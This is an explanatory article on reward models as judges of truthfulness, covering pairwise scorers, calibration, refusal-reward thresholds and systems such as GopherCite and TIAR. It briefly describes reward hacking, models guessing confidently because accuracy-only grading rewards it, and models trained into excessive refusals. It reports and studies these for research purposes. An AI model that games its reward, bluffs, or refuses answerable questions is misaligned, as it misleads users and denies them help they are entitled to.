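# Reward models as judges of truthfulness: using a learned scorer to select or train honest refusals

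## What is a reward model, and what is it asked to judge?

A reward model is a model trained to score a language model's output. It takes a question and an answer and returns a number that predicts how a person, or a check against a reference answer, would rate that answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the technique to problems whose goals people can recognise but not easily write down, such as a good summary or a helpful reply.

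Truthfulness is awkward for a reward model to judge. A language model will often produce a fluent wrong answer when "I don't know" would have served the user better. Declining to answer for lack of the knowledge or evidence to answer correctly is an honest refusal, which many papers call abstention. A system can use a reward model to get honest refusals by filtering, which shows an answer only if its score is high enough, or by training, which uses the scores to gradually change how the language model responds. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tried both on the same model in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*

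### One question, four answers

Take the question "In what year did Australia's federal parliament first sit in Canberra?" The correct answer is 1927. The language model that produces the answers goes by the name *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. A policy usually picks each word partly at random, so four runs can give four different answers. Suppose a reward model scores them like this:

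| Sampled answer | Score | Score minus the average of the four |
|---|---|---|
| "1927." | 1.6 | +1.1 |
| "In 1913, when the new capital received its name at a ceremony on the site." | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| "I don't know." | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| "1988." | −0.7 | −1.2 |

(Canberra did get its name in 1913, and the present Parliament House opened in 1988, so both wrong answers are plausible slips.)

A system that uses the reward model to select an answer would return "1927", which scored highest. It could also set a release threshold and return "I don't know" when the score falls below it, as DeepMind's GopherCite did in 2022. A system that uses the reward model for training would instead adjust the policy to make answers with above-average scores more probable and the rest less so. With these numbers, the update correctly makes "1927" more likely, but it also makes the 1913 answer more likely and the refusal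 less likely, because the detailed wrong answer outscored the refusal. Whether a refusal should outscore a wrong guess depends on how bad a mistake would be, and developers have to build that into the score.

### How a scorer learns from pairs

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave the standard recipe its familiar form. It describes how a team at OpenAI built InstructGPT, a precursor of ChatGPT. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs of a preferred and a less preferred answer, with six pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. To make the scorer, the team removed a language model's last layer, which outputs words, and had the model output a single number instead.

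The link between numbers and preferences comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises, over all the pairs:

loss = −ln σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

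Suppose a rater preferred "1927" to the 1913 answer. Their scores were 1.6 and 0.9, so the difference is 0.7, σ(0.7) is about 0.67, and the loss is about 0.40. Had the rater preferred the 1913 answer, the difference would be −0.7 and the loss about 1.10, and training would narrow the gap between the scores and eventually reverse their order. The formula has no term for the year parliament actually moved. The scorer may learn to reward correctness if the raters checked the facts, but it learns to reward how an answer reads if they judged by that instead.

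The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, as Lambert points out, so adding 5 to both doesn't change it. Since each pair compares answers to the same question, scores for one question can also be much higher than scores for another without increasing the loss. A score of 1.6 therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed probability of being correct, which makes it hard to set one release threshold for all questions. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the answers their contractors had written averaged zero, but this doesn't remove the variation between questions.

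The labels are noisy too. The contractors who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a side experiment, reward models predicted the preferences of the contractors they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6%. Even with better labels, a single score per answer cannot represent circular preferences, where raters favour A over B, B over C, and C over A (*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, 2024).

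### Scorers of other kinds

Where reference answers exist, developers can train a classifier of correctness, which Lambert and others call an outcome reward model. They label each answer individually, without pairs, as 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, and train the model to predict the label, so its output can be read as the probability that the answer is correct. Terven and colleagues built one from Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. They had the model answer 2,000 trivia questions four times each, marked the 8,000 answers against references, and trained a small add-on to predict the mark from the question and answer alone. Some researchers have instead trained on pairs of correct and incorrect answers with the pairwise loss, which Lambert blames for much of the confusion over terms. This produces a pairwise scorer that may well track correctness, but its scores still have no fixed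 zero point.

An LLM judge is a language model given grading instructions in its prompt, with no special training. It takes a question and one or more answers, and outputs a grade or a winner. The widely copied prompt that Lambert reproduces includes instructions to ignore the order and length of the answers, which suggests that both can affect the result.

The simplest scorer is a program that compares the answer with a stored reference. Terven and colleagues used exact matching, in which the program tidies up the text and accepts an answer only if it equals one of the listed forms. Such a program can supply rewards and labels during training, but it cannot score answers to new questions from users, because no reference is stored for them. It can also be too strict. When the team reviewed 150 responses by hand, with AI help, they found 40 correct answers that the program had marked wrong.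 They confirmed all 64 that it had marked correct. They had chosen the sample to cover different situations, so 40 in 150 is not an overall error rate. But every error they found was a correct answer marked wrong, and a classifier trained on such labels will tend to learn that correct answers in unusual wording are wrong.

Strictly speaking, only the pairwise scorer and the classifier are reward models, because the LLM judge and the matching program aren't trained to predict ratings. In practice, any of the four can supply the score.

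### From score to behaviour

**Best-of-N** means sampling N answers and returning the one with the highest score. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) stress in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, that this leaves the policy unchanged. Every question requires enough computation to generate N answers.

**Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty** changes the policy by training it to maximise the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a frozen earlier copy. The penalty is meant to limit reward hacking, in which training for the score alone can lead the policy to produce text that scores well without being any better. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the frozen copy.

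**PPO** (proximal policy optimization) is the algorithm used to train InstructGPT. It computes the ratio of each output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and stops rewarding further change once that ratio leaves a set range. It also needs a separate network to estimate the expected reward.

**GRPO** (group relative policy optimization) drops that network. It samples a group of answers to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, as in the last column of the table above, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Whether an answer is reinforced or discouraged therefore depends on the other answers in its group.

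**DPO** (direct preference optimization) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. For the best policy under the KL-penalised objective, the reward equals β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the frozen copy's, plus a term that depends only on the question. DPO substitutes this expression for the reward in the pairwise loss.

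### Preferred, supported, true, believed

None of these methods determines what the score should measure. It could measure at least four things, and the Canberra question can distinguish all of them.

Suppose the user pastes in a visitors' leaflet that misprints the year as 1972. A hurried rater with no reference book may *prefer* the 1913 answer, which mentions a ceremony and sounds informed. The source *supports* 1972, but the *true* answer is 1927. Now suppose that, without the leaflet, twenty samples from the policy give 1913 nine times, 1927 five times, 1988 four times and other years twice. The policy is right one time in four, so it has no good grounds to *believe* any of these years, and by that standard the best response is "I don't know". A reply of "1927" would be true, but it would be a lucky guess. Researchers often turn counts like these into knowledge labels, which mark whether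 a given model knows a given answer.

So four scorers could produce four different winners, each correct by that scorer's standard. The distinction between being supported and being true is established. Terven and colleagues call a conflict with the supplied text or instructions a faithfulness error, and a conflict with verifiable facts about the world a factuality error.

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues measured preference, support and truth separately, with preference as their main measure. For support, they counted how often a model added information that was absent from its source text, and found rates of 41% for the older GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT. For truth, they used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They did not measure honesty, because that would have required comparing the model's output with its "belief" about the correct answer, and they saw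 no way to read a belief out of a black box. Repeated sampling is a partial substitute, but it only measures how consistent a policy is, and a policy can be consistently wrong.

The InstructGPT project also shows how easily the standards get mixed. Where the criteria conflicted, the team put helpfulness first in the data used to train the reward model, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished policy.

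### Two kinds of refusal

Language models also decline requests for reasons other than ignorance. In one of the safety examples that Malik and colleagues print, a user asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The preferred response declines because of the risk of infection and scarring, and the three dispreferred ones comply. In the benchmark's factuality example, by contrast, the preferred response accurately answers a question about the formats of cricket, and the other three contain subtle errors.

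The two kinds of refusal can be worded almost identically ("I'm sorry, but I can't…"), but a scorer needs different information to judge them. It has to recognise danger in the tattoo gun request, while for the Canberra question it has to estimate whether this particular policy would get the year right. Good performance on harmful requests is therefore weak evidence that a scorer can judge honest refusals.

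An honest refusal is warranted when the policy would probably have answered wrongly, or when the question has no supported answer. For example, "In what year did the Australian parliament move to Perth?" has no answer because the parliament never moved there. A refusal can be truthful but uninformative, and TruthfulQA rates answers on both truth and informativeness. When Ouyang and colleagues instructed their models to reply "I have no comment" if uncertain, the trained models tended to be truthful and uninformative, while the original GPT-3 was more prone to confident falsehoods.

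### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

A system that may decline needs at least two figures to describe it. *Coverage* is the share of questions it answers. *Selective risk* is the share of wrong answers among the questions it answers. Suppose a classifier of correctness scores one answer to each of ten questions, and the system releases an answer only when the estimated probability exceeds 0.7:

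| Question | Estimated probability of being correct | Actually correct? | Released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.8 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.8 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.8 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.8 | no | yes |
| 6 | 0.6 | yes | no |
| 7 | 0.6 | yes | no |
| 8 | 0.6 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.6 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.6 | no | no |

The system answers five of ten questions and gets one wrong, so coverage is 50% and selective risk is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises coverage to 100% and selective risk to 40%. At a threshold of 0.85, the system answers nothing, so coverage is zero and selective risk is undefined because there are no answers to check for errors. A low selective risk means little unless we also know the coverage.

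*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In the table, the answers scored 0.8 are correct four times in five, so those scores are exactly calibrated. The answers scored 0.6 are correct two times in five, so the classifier is overconfident there, and the calibrated score would be 0.4. Lowering those scores to 0.4 would not change the order of the answers or the results at a threshold of 0.7, but at a threshold of 0.5 it would cut coverage from 100% to 50%.

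Terven and colleagues saw the same effect on a larger scale. They prompted Qwen3-14B to assess whether its own trivia answers were correct, measured the probability it gave to "True" against "False", and recalibrated that probability on 500 separate questions. Recalibration did not change the ranking of the answers, and a correct answer still outscored a wrong one 78% of the time. But at the thresholds they tested, 0.65 and 0.85, average coverage fell from 71% to 20%, and the error rate among released answers fell from 36% to 23%.

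## When should saying "I don't know" score higher than answering?

A release threshold of 0.5 or 0.85 makes sense only in relation to the cost of a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −L, where L is the penalty for being wrong. If an answer has probability p of being correct, giving it earns on average:

p − (1 − p)L

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses L points and a refusal scores 0, answering has the higher expected score when the probability that the answer is correct exceeds L/(1 + L). With L = 1 this threshold is one half, so answering is better whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. The threshold rises to 0.75 with L = 3 and 0.9 with L = 9.

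In the ten-question table above, releasing only the answers scored above 0.7 gave four correct answers, one wrong one and five refusals, while releasing everything gave six correct and four wrong. With no penalty for wrong answers, releasing everything scores 6 points and using the threshold scores 4. With L = 1, the threshold is better by 3 points to 2, and with L = 3, by 1 to −6. With L = 9, using the threshold scores −5, so refusing all ten questions would be better, since that scores 0.

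The rule also depends on calibration. For L = 1 the break-even point is 0.5, and the classifier gave every answer at least 0.6, so following the rule means releasing them all. That loses a point, because only 40% of the answers scored 0.6 were correct.

C. K. Chow worked out this rule in 1970 for classifiers with a reject option, such as a machine that reads handwriting and can pass an illegible letter to a clerk. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, applies it to language models and gives the break-even probability for any three rewards:

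p* = (refusal − wrong) / (correct − wrong)

Only the relative spacing of the three rewards affects p*, so adding the same number to all of them or doubling them all leaves it unchanged. GRPO's normalisation also cancels such changes.

### Thresholds implied by published rewards

Any set of training rewards implies a break-even probability. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares a binary reward, which scores refusals as errors, with a ternary reward. *BARREL* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) penalizes refusals half as much as errors. The KnowRL training method gives 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for an error. The table applies these rewards to the Canberra question, which the policy answered correctly in five of twenty samples (p = 0.25).

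| Source of the rewards | Correct, refusal, wrong | Break-even probability | Average reward for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.25 | answer |
| Wei and colleagues, binary | 1, −1, −1 | 0 | −0.5 | answer |
| Yang and colleagues | 1, −0.5, −1 | 1/4 | −0.5 | tie |
| Wei and colleagues, ternary | 1, 0, −1 | 1/2 | −0.5 | refuse |
| KnowRL | 2, 1, −1 | 2/3 | −0.25 | refuse |

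If refusals and errors earn the same reward, as in the first two rows, guessing is the better choice whenever it has any chance of being right. A negative reward for refusing can still favour refusing on hard questions, as long as errors earn a lower one.

These thresholds apply to a policy that maximises its reward and accurately estimates its chance of being right, but trained models can be far from that. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical exam questions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. After training, Qwen-3-4B refused 16% of about 100 test questions, and Granite-3.3-2B refused 78%.

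### Why common grading favours guessing

Most public benchmarks score models by accuracy alone. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compared language models to students who guess on hard exam questions when they are unsure. They argued that confident errors persist because the main benchmarks penalise uncertainty, and that adding specialised hallucination tests won't help until those benchmarks stop doing so.

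They argue that the errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Their fuller version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), treats any language model as a classifier of statements that accepts those to which it gives more than a certain probability. They prove that the model's rate of generated errors is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier. Facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, are hard to classify. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

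Later training can reduce these errors, but accuracy-based grading makes this harder. Under right-or-wrong grading, a refusal always scores 0. At least one possible answer has some chance of being correct, and therefore an expected score above 0, so refusing is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Only one of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and the credit was minimal.

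Their main example comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini refused often and made far fewer errors, yet its accuracy was slightly lower. Ravikumar re-scored published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024 with L = 1. GPT-4o fell from second place to sixth, and all eight models scored below zero, so refusing every question would have scored higher. A system does better than that only if the share of its answers that are correct exceeds the break-even probability, and the highest share among the eight was 47%.

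Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics" as a remedy, which state the scoring in the question itself. They tested the idea with a simple method for reducing errors, in which a model answers twice and refuses if it judges the two answers inconsistent. With no rubric in the prompt, the method raised Gemini 3 Pro's score at L = 1 from 0.43 to 0.52 but cut its accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected it. With the rubric stated, the method improved the scores of all four models tested at every penalty. This included a penalty of zero, where the prompt told the model always to guess and the method picked the better of two answers.

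Even when told the penalty, the models did not judge their own knowledge well. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four scored below zero without the method, so they were still answering too often. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so ordinary prompts are more realistic tests.

Ravikumar considers the more basic objection that benchmark reform may not be necessary, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have improved their models' refusals through further training without any of these changes. The reply relies partly on AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets that test whether models refuse when they should. Training for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average in its tests, but these compared only two pairs of models, which is weak evidence that reform is necessary. Ravikumar also points out that benchmarks mainly affect which models developers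 release, and affect training directly only when developers also train on them.

### What happens when refusals earn nothing extra

To test the effect on training, Yang and colleagues first trained a model on worked examples, some of which ended in "I don't know", and then applied GRPO with the rewards in the table. When they repeated the experiment but gave refusals the same reward as wrong answers, the model almost never admitted ignorance, even though it had learned to refuse from the examples.

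Their other results fit this. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused 17.9% of test questions after the worked examples and 29.7% after GRPO with the intermediate refusal reward. The same model trained with ordinary GRPO, without the examples or the refusal reward, refused 0.27%. The ablation is stronger evidence than this comparison because it changes only the refusal reward. Setting that reward too high caused excessive refusals.

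Refusals disappear under a binary reward because GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Of the four Canberra answers, one is correct, two are wrong and one is a refusal. When they are scored against the reference with the binary reward, their average is −0.5. The refusal earns −1, the same as a wrong answer, so training makes it less likely. With the ternary reward, the average is −0.25 and the refusal earns 0, so training makes it more likely. The ternary reward favors the refusal whenever the group has more wrong answers than correct ones, which is the one-half threshold applied to a group of answers.

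Wei and colleagues point out that when a group contains only refusals and wrong answers, the binary reward gives every response the same score, so training does not favor the refusals. The binary reward can therefore discourage refusals when a group includes correct answers, but it can never encourage them.

### How researchers label what a model knows

Some training methods need to know in advance which questions a model should refuse. Researchers usually ask the model each question many times, compare the answers with a reference, and label the question unknown if the number of correct answers falls below a cut-off. They treat a refusal as warranted for those questions. Cheng and colleagues drew ten samples per question in 2024. Wei and colleagues drew 256 for their comparison methods, and labelled a question unknown only if all 256 answers were wrong. Yang and colleagues also labelled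 a question known if the model answered it correctly just once.

Changing the number of samples or the cut-off can reverse a question's label. The table gives the chance that a question is labeled "known", assuming independent samples.

| Rule for "known" | Model is right 1% of the time | Right 25% of the time | Right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample, correct | 1% | 25% | 90% |
| At least 1 of 10 correct | 10% | 94% | almost 100% |
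| At least 1 of 256 correct | 92% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| More than 5 of 10 correct | almost 0% | 2% | almost 100% |
| All 10 correct | almost 0% | almost 0% | 35% |

With 256 samples and the lenient cut-off, the label "known" includes questions that the model almost always gets wrong, which can conflict with the payoff rule. A developer who trained on these labels and then used rewards of 1, 0 and −1 would first teach the policy to answer the Canberra question and then teach it to refuse. The labels would be consistent with the payoff rule if a question counted as known only when the share of correct samples exceeded the break-even probability.

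Strict labels can also make a model refuse too often. Jha and colleagues replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" wherever the original model had answered wrongly. After supervised training on these labels, about 60% of responses were refusals, compared with about 30% when they instead replaced the answers to a random 30% of the questions. They attribute the weaker results after reinforcement learning to these excess refusals, and suggest limiting refusals to 20–30% of the examples.

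Labels for when one model should say "I don't know" don't fit another model. Before any training, Granite-3.3-2B answered 46.8% of the medical questions correctly and Qwen-3-4B answered 67.5%. If each label depended on whether a single answer was correct, at least a fifth of the questions would need different labels for the two models.

Labels also become outdated as training changes which questions a model can answer. Wei and colleagues tried adding fixed labels to their ternary reward. On questions labelled unknown, a refusal earned 1 and any other response −1, so a model that had since learned the answer would lose a point for giving it. Adding the labels lowered the average truthfulness score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) from 25.6 to 23.2 across four benchmarks. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to labels that no longer matched the model's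 knowledge. The plain ternary reward avoids this problem because it checks each new answer instead of using labels.

### Ignorance, impossible questions and missing evidence

"I don't know" can be the right response for different reasons. The policy may not have learned when parliament first sat in Canberra, although the answer exists and another model may have learned it. The question about parliament's move to Perth has no answer. If a user asks how many guests the visitors' leaflet lists for the opening ceremony, and the leaflet gives no number, the evidence is missing, though another document might supply it.

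How to label a question depends on why "I don't know" is the right response. Models differ in what they know, so a label for ignorance has to come from sampling that particular model. An impossible question has the same label for every model. When the evidence is missing, the label applies to the question and the supplied documents together, so it has to change if a search adds a better document.

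Ravikumar draws a similar line between model-level and environment-level unanswerability. A question about the current time in a particular village is unanswerable at the environment level if the model has no tool for looking it up. Benchmark designers can label such questions now, but deciding what is beyond a particular model's knowledge remains an open problem.

If all 256 answers fail the check, the model may lack the relevant knowledge, the question may have a false premise, or the reference may be wrong, and sampling alone can't show which. Ravikumar cites an audit of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, that found errors in 6.49% of its questions. When the reference is wrong, the check rejects every correct answer, so the label "unknown" reflects the benchmark's mistake.

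Training on one kind of refusal can still carry over to another. Yang and colleagues trained models on factual questions that had answers, and the models then refused over 96% of a separate set of unanswerable questions. That is encouraging, but a model that refused every question would score 100% on this test.

### Rewards that change with difficulty

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, estimate difficulty during training, so their estimate keeps up with the model. From each group of answers that GRPO samples (eight in their experiments), they leave out the refusals and compute p̂, the share of the remaining answers that are correct. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1, refusing avoids an expected loss of 1 − p̂ and gives up an expected gain of p̂. They take the difference as the ideal reward for a refusal:

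refusal reward = (1 − p̂) − p̂ = 1 − 2p̂

The reward for refusing is 1 − 2p, where p is the share of attempts that succeed, so it runs from 1 if every attempt fails to −1 if all succeed. Pan and colleagues criticise the ordinary ternary reward for fixing the threshold at one half regardless of difficulty, but their own formula keeps the same threshold. Answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so refusing scores higher only when p is below one half. The formula does strengthen the incentive, because it doubles the gap between refusing and answering from 1 − 2p to 2 − 4p. In effect, the derivation counts the value of answering twice, once in the reward for refusing and again when refusing is compared with answering.

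Using this reward directly in GRPO has a side effect they call the coupling problem. In the Canberra group, one of three attempts is correct, so p̂ is 1/3 and the refusal's reward rises from 0 to 1/3. That raises the group average, and the correct answer's normalised reward falls from 1.51 to 1.35. Correct answers therefore get less reinforcement on questions where they are rare. In their test of this version, accuracy was 0.76 percentage points lower than with the ordinary ternary reward.

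TIAR therefore normalises the ordinary rewards first, then adds 1 − 2p̂ only to the refusals. In the example, the refusal's value rises from 0.30 to 0.63, and the other three values don't change.

The method assumes that eight responses are enough to estimate a question's difficulty fairly. If six of them are refusals, p̂ is estimated from only two answers, and if all eight are, TIAR makes no adjustment. The method also depends on the accuracy of the LLM judge that marks the answers, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Every training question had a reference answer, so p̂ measures gaps in the model's knowledge. AbstentionBench, which was used for testing, also includes questions with false premises or missing context.

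TIAR beat the fixed ternary reward on only 17 of 31 AbstentionBench datasets by F1 score, which combines the share of questions warranting refusal that a model refuses with the share of its refusals that are warranted. Pan and colleagues ran each training set-up only once, so a margin this small could easily be chance.

Changing the threshold requires someone to say how bad a mistake would be. Pan and colleagues describe an alternative by Wu and colleagues in which the user supplies a risk level t between 0 and 1, and a refusal earns 2t − 1. With 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, Chow's rule gives t as the break-even probability of being correct.

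## How does a reward model choose among answers and decide when to decline?

Chow's rule compares the probability that an answer is correct with a break-even value. A pairwise reward model doesn't output that probability, only a score that ranks answers to the same question. A system that can decline also needs to know whether the top-ranked answer is good enough to show. Even a perfect ranking doesn't provide this, because every sampled answer may be wrong.

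### Why a good ranking doesn't give a good threshold

Suppose the policy never learned that Edmund Barton was Australia's first prime minister, and it proposes Alfred Deakin and Henry Parkes. The table shows how two reward models might score these answers and two of the Canberra answers. Scorer B gives the same scores as Scorer A, except that it adds 2 to every score on the prime minister question.

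| Question | Answer | Correct? | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sitting in Canberra | 1927 | yes | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| First sitting in Canberra | 1913 | no | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| First prime minister | Alfred Deakin | no | −0.3 | 1.7 |
| First prime minister | Henry Parkes | no | −1.0 | 1.0 |

Both scorers rank "1927" and "Alfred Deakin" first for their respective questions. With Scorer A and a release threshold of 1.2, the system shows "1927" and replaces "Alfred Deakin" with "I don't know". With Scorer B, it shows both, and no threshold would release the correct answer, "1927", while withholding "Alfred Deakin".

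Pairwise training cannot distinguish two scorers that differ only by adding the same amount to every answer to a given question, because its loss depends only on score differences within a question. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, write this shift as r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to question x, and show that it also leaves pairwise accuracy and best-of-N choices unchanged. Training on ratings of individual answers does constrain c(x), because it pulls each score towards that answer's rating.

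*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) defines h as the probability that an answer to question x with score r is correct, which is the quantity needed to set a threshold. Ranking works if h rises with the score on each question. Using a single threshold for all questions also requires that a given score correspond to roughly the same probability across questions.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six open reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on pairs and three on ratings. They used HelpSteer, a set of answers that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. A threshold that kept 30% of the answers on one part of the data kept 26–35% on the other part. On a related dataset, HelpSteer2, it kept 46–60% for five of the six models. The answers and the raters differ between the two datasets, so some of that increase may reflect better answers. A threshold set to limit the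 share of unhelpful answers transferred better, and that share stayed within five percentage points of its original value for four of the six models.

The scores contained useful information about differences between prompts. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski adjusted each score by subtracting the average score of separately generated answers to the same prompt, the average helpfulness of the top-scoring 30% fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. It fell by at least 0.15 points for each of the three models trained on pairs, so they had learned something about which prompts had good answers even though their training loss didn't require it.

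Even so, the six models' selections fell short mainly because they took answers from the wrong prompts. This lost 0.36 to 0.48 points compared with the best selection the ratings allowed, while misordering answers to the same prompt lost at most 0.055. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure the first kind of error. In a training experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, a version that learned only the differences within each prompt ordered 76.1% of pairs correctly. A version that also learned each prompt's average rating ordered 75.3% correctly, but the answers it selected were rated 0.12 points higher. These experiments measured helpfulness, and the gap could be larger or smaller for factual correctness.

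### GopherCite: one reward model for both decisions

GopherCite, the DeepMind system described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022), used a single reward model both to pick an answer and to decide whether to show it. The system sent the user's question to Google Search and gave the resulting pages to a 280-billion-parameter language model, which generated up to 64 answers, each with a verbatim quote from one page. The reward model scored them all, and the system returned the highest-scoring answer, or "I don't know" if that score fell below a fixed threshold. DeepMind trained the language model always to answer, so every refusal came from the threshold.

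The reward model started as a language model with 7 billion parameters. Its training data came from raters who saw two answers to a question, each with its quote. They marked whether each answer was *plausible* (a reasonable reply to the question) and whether it was *supported* (the quote was enough to show the whole answer was true). They then chose the answer they preferred. The team used only raters who had agreed with the researchers at least 85% of the time in a screening test.

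People rated 27,425 of the 33,242 pairs in the training set. The researchers built the other 5,817 from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, by turning its claims into questions and pairing a right answer with a wrong one, or a real quote with an irrelevant one. They rated 50 of these pairs themselves and agreed with the automatic preference 87% of the time.

The loss was the average of the pairwise loss and a second loss for predicting whether an individual answer was both supported and plausible. The second loss used labels for single answers, so it provided information about absolute quality that pairwise comparisons do not. This may have helped one threshold work across different questions. Like the raters, the reward model received only the question, the answer and the quote, so it could not check whether the rest of the page contradicted the quote.

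Menick and colleagues tested the system on filtered subsets of two public datasets, with 115 short factual questions from Natural Questions and 121 requests for explanations from ELI5, which draws on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The table shows the percentage of answers that raters judged supported and plausible, with 90% confidence intervals.

| Method | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
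| One answer, supervised training only | 50.4 ± 7.7 | 36.4 ± 7.2 |
| One answer, after reinforcement learning | 60.9 ± 7.5 | 46.3 ± 7.5 |
| Best of 64, supervised training only | 80.0 ± 6.1 | 57.9 ± 7.4 |
| Best of N, after reinforcement learning | 74.8 ± 6.7 (N = 64) | 66.9 ± 7.0 (N = 16) |
| Dataset's own answer and evidence | 83.5 ± 5.7 | none available |

Choosing among 64 answers raised the supervised model's result on Natural Questions by almost 30 percentage points, far more than the uncertainty in either figure. The test was too small to show whether the best version fell short of the dataset's own answers. The team chose N = 64 and N = 16 because they worked best on these same questions, which probably inflates the results a little.

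Adding the threshold improved the results again. When GopherCite answered 70% of the questions, over 90% of its answers on Natural Questions and over 80% on ELI5 were supported and plausible. The Natural Questions figure is based on about 80 answers, so its interval is roughly ±5.5 points by the same formula. Menick and colleagues varied the threshold on the test questions themselves, so the figures show that low scores identified bad answers in that set, but not how well a threshold chosen in advance would work on new questions.

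They also tried thresholds on likelihood, the probability the language model assigned to its answer, using the supervised model in one version and the policy trained with reinforcement learning in another. The reward threshold gave better answers than either at the same coverage. An appendix extends the comparison to a second reward model trained on an additional 4,000 ELI5 comparisons.

Nearly all the test questions had good answers, because the team kept only Natural Questions items with reference answers and ELI5 items whose top human answer cited a source. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the threshold would lead the system to decline questions that have no answer.

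### Supported answers that are false

Menick and colleagues also ran GopherCite on TruthfulQA, choosing the best of 16 answers. Raters judged 59.3% of the answers supported and plausible, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Almost all of the answers (96.9%) were informative, but only 22.4% were truthful. The original language model, prompted to answer without quotes, gave truthful answers more often (31.0%).

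When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan, "it gives you wings". Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported, but separately marked it as untrue. In another case, GopherCite answered that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, and it supplied a quote about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

Better raters would not fully solve this. As Menick and colleagues point out, a truthful answer about Red Bull needs a page that denies that the drink gives people wings, and hardly anyone would write one. GopherCite correctly answered a question about how much of the brain people use because it found an article debunking the 10% myth. A higher threshold wouldn't reliably catch the Red Bull error either, because the reward model learned from raters who applied the same standard of support and may well score such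 an answer highly.

### Letting a refusal compete with the answers

A system can also score "I don't know" as another candidate and return it if it scores highest. This helps with a pairwise reward model because the constant c(x) is added to the refusal's score too, so it cancels out when candidates are compared. If Scorer A gives a refusal on the prime minister question 0.5, Scorer B gives it 2.5, and the refusal scores higher than "Deakin" under both.

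The scorer still has to learn where a refusal belongs in the ranking, so its training pairs must include refusals. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) made such pairs from questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. They removed the relevant passage and related ones from the supplied documents, and marked a response that abstained as better than any that attempted an answer. They measured whether a scorer puts the two responses in the right order. This test doesn't show how often a refusal would outscore dozens of answers at once, which is much harder.

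Suppose the policy doesn't know the answer, so all N of its sampled answers are wrong, and each has a 10% chance of outscoring the refusal. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one wrong answer wins is:

1 − 0.9^N

| Number of answers N | Chance that a wrong answer beats the refusal | Chance per answer needed to keep the total at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 2.6% |
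| 10 | 65% | 1.05% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 0.16% |

With 64 samples, a scorer that ranks nine out of ten wrong answers below the refusal would almost never refuse, because each extra answer is another chance for a wrong one to outscore the refusal. A fixed release threshold has the same problem. A developer who changes the number of samples therefore has to reset the threshold, or the margin by which an answer must beat the refusal.

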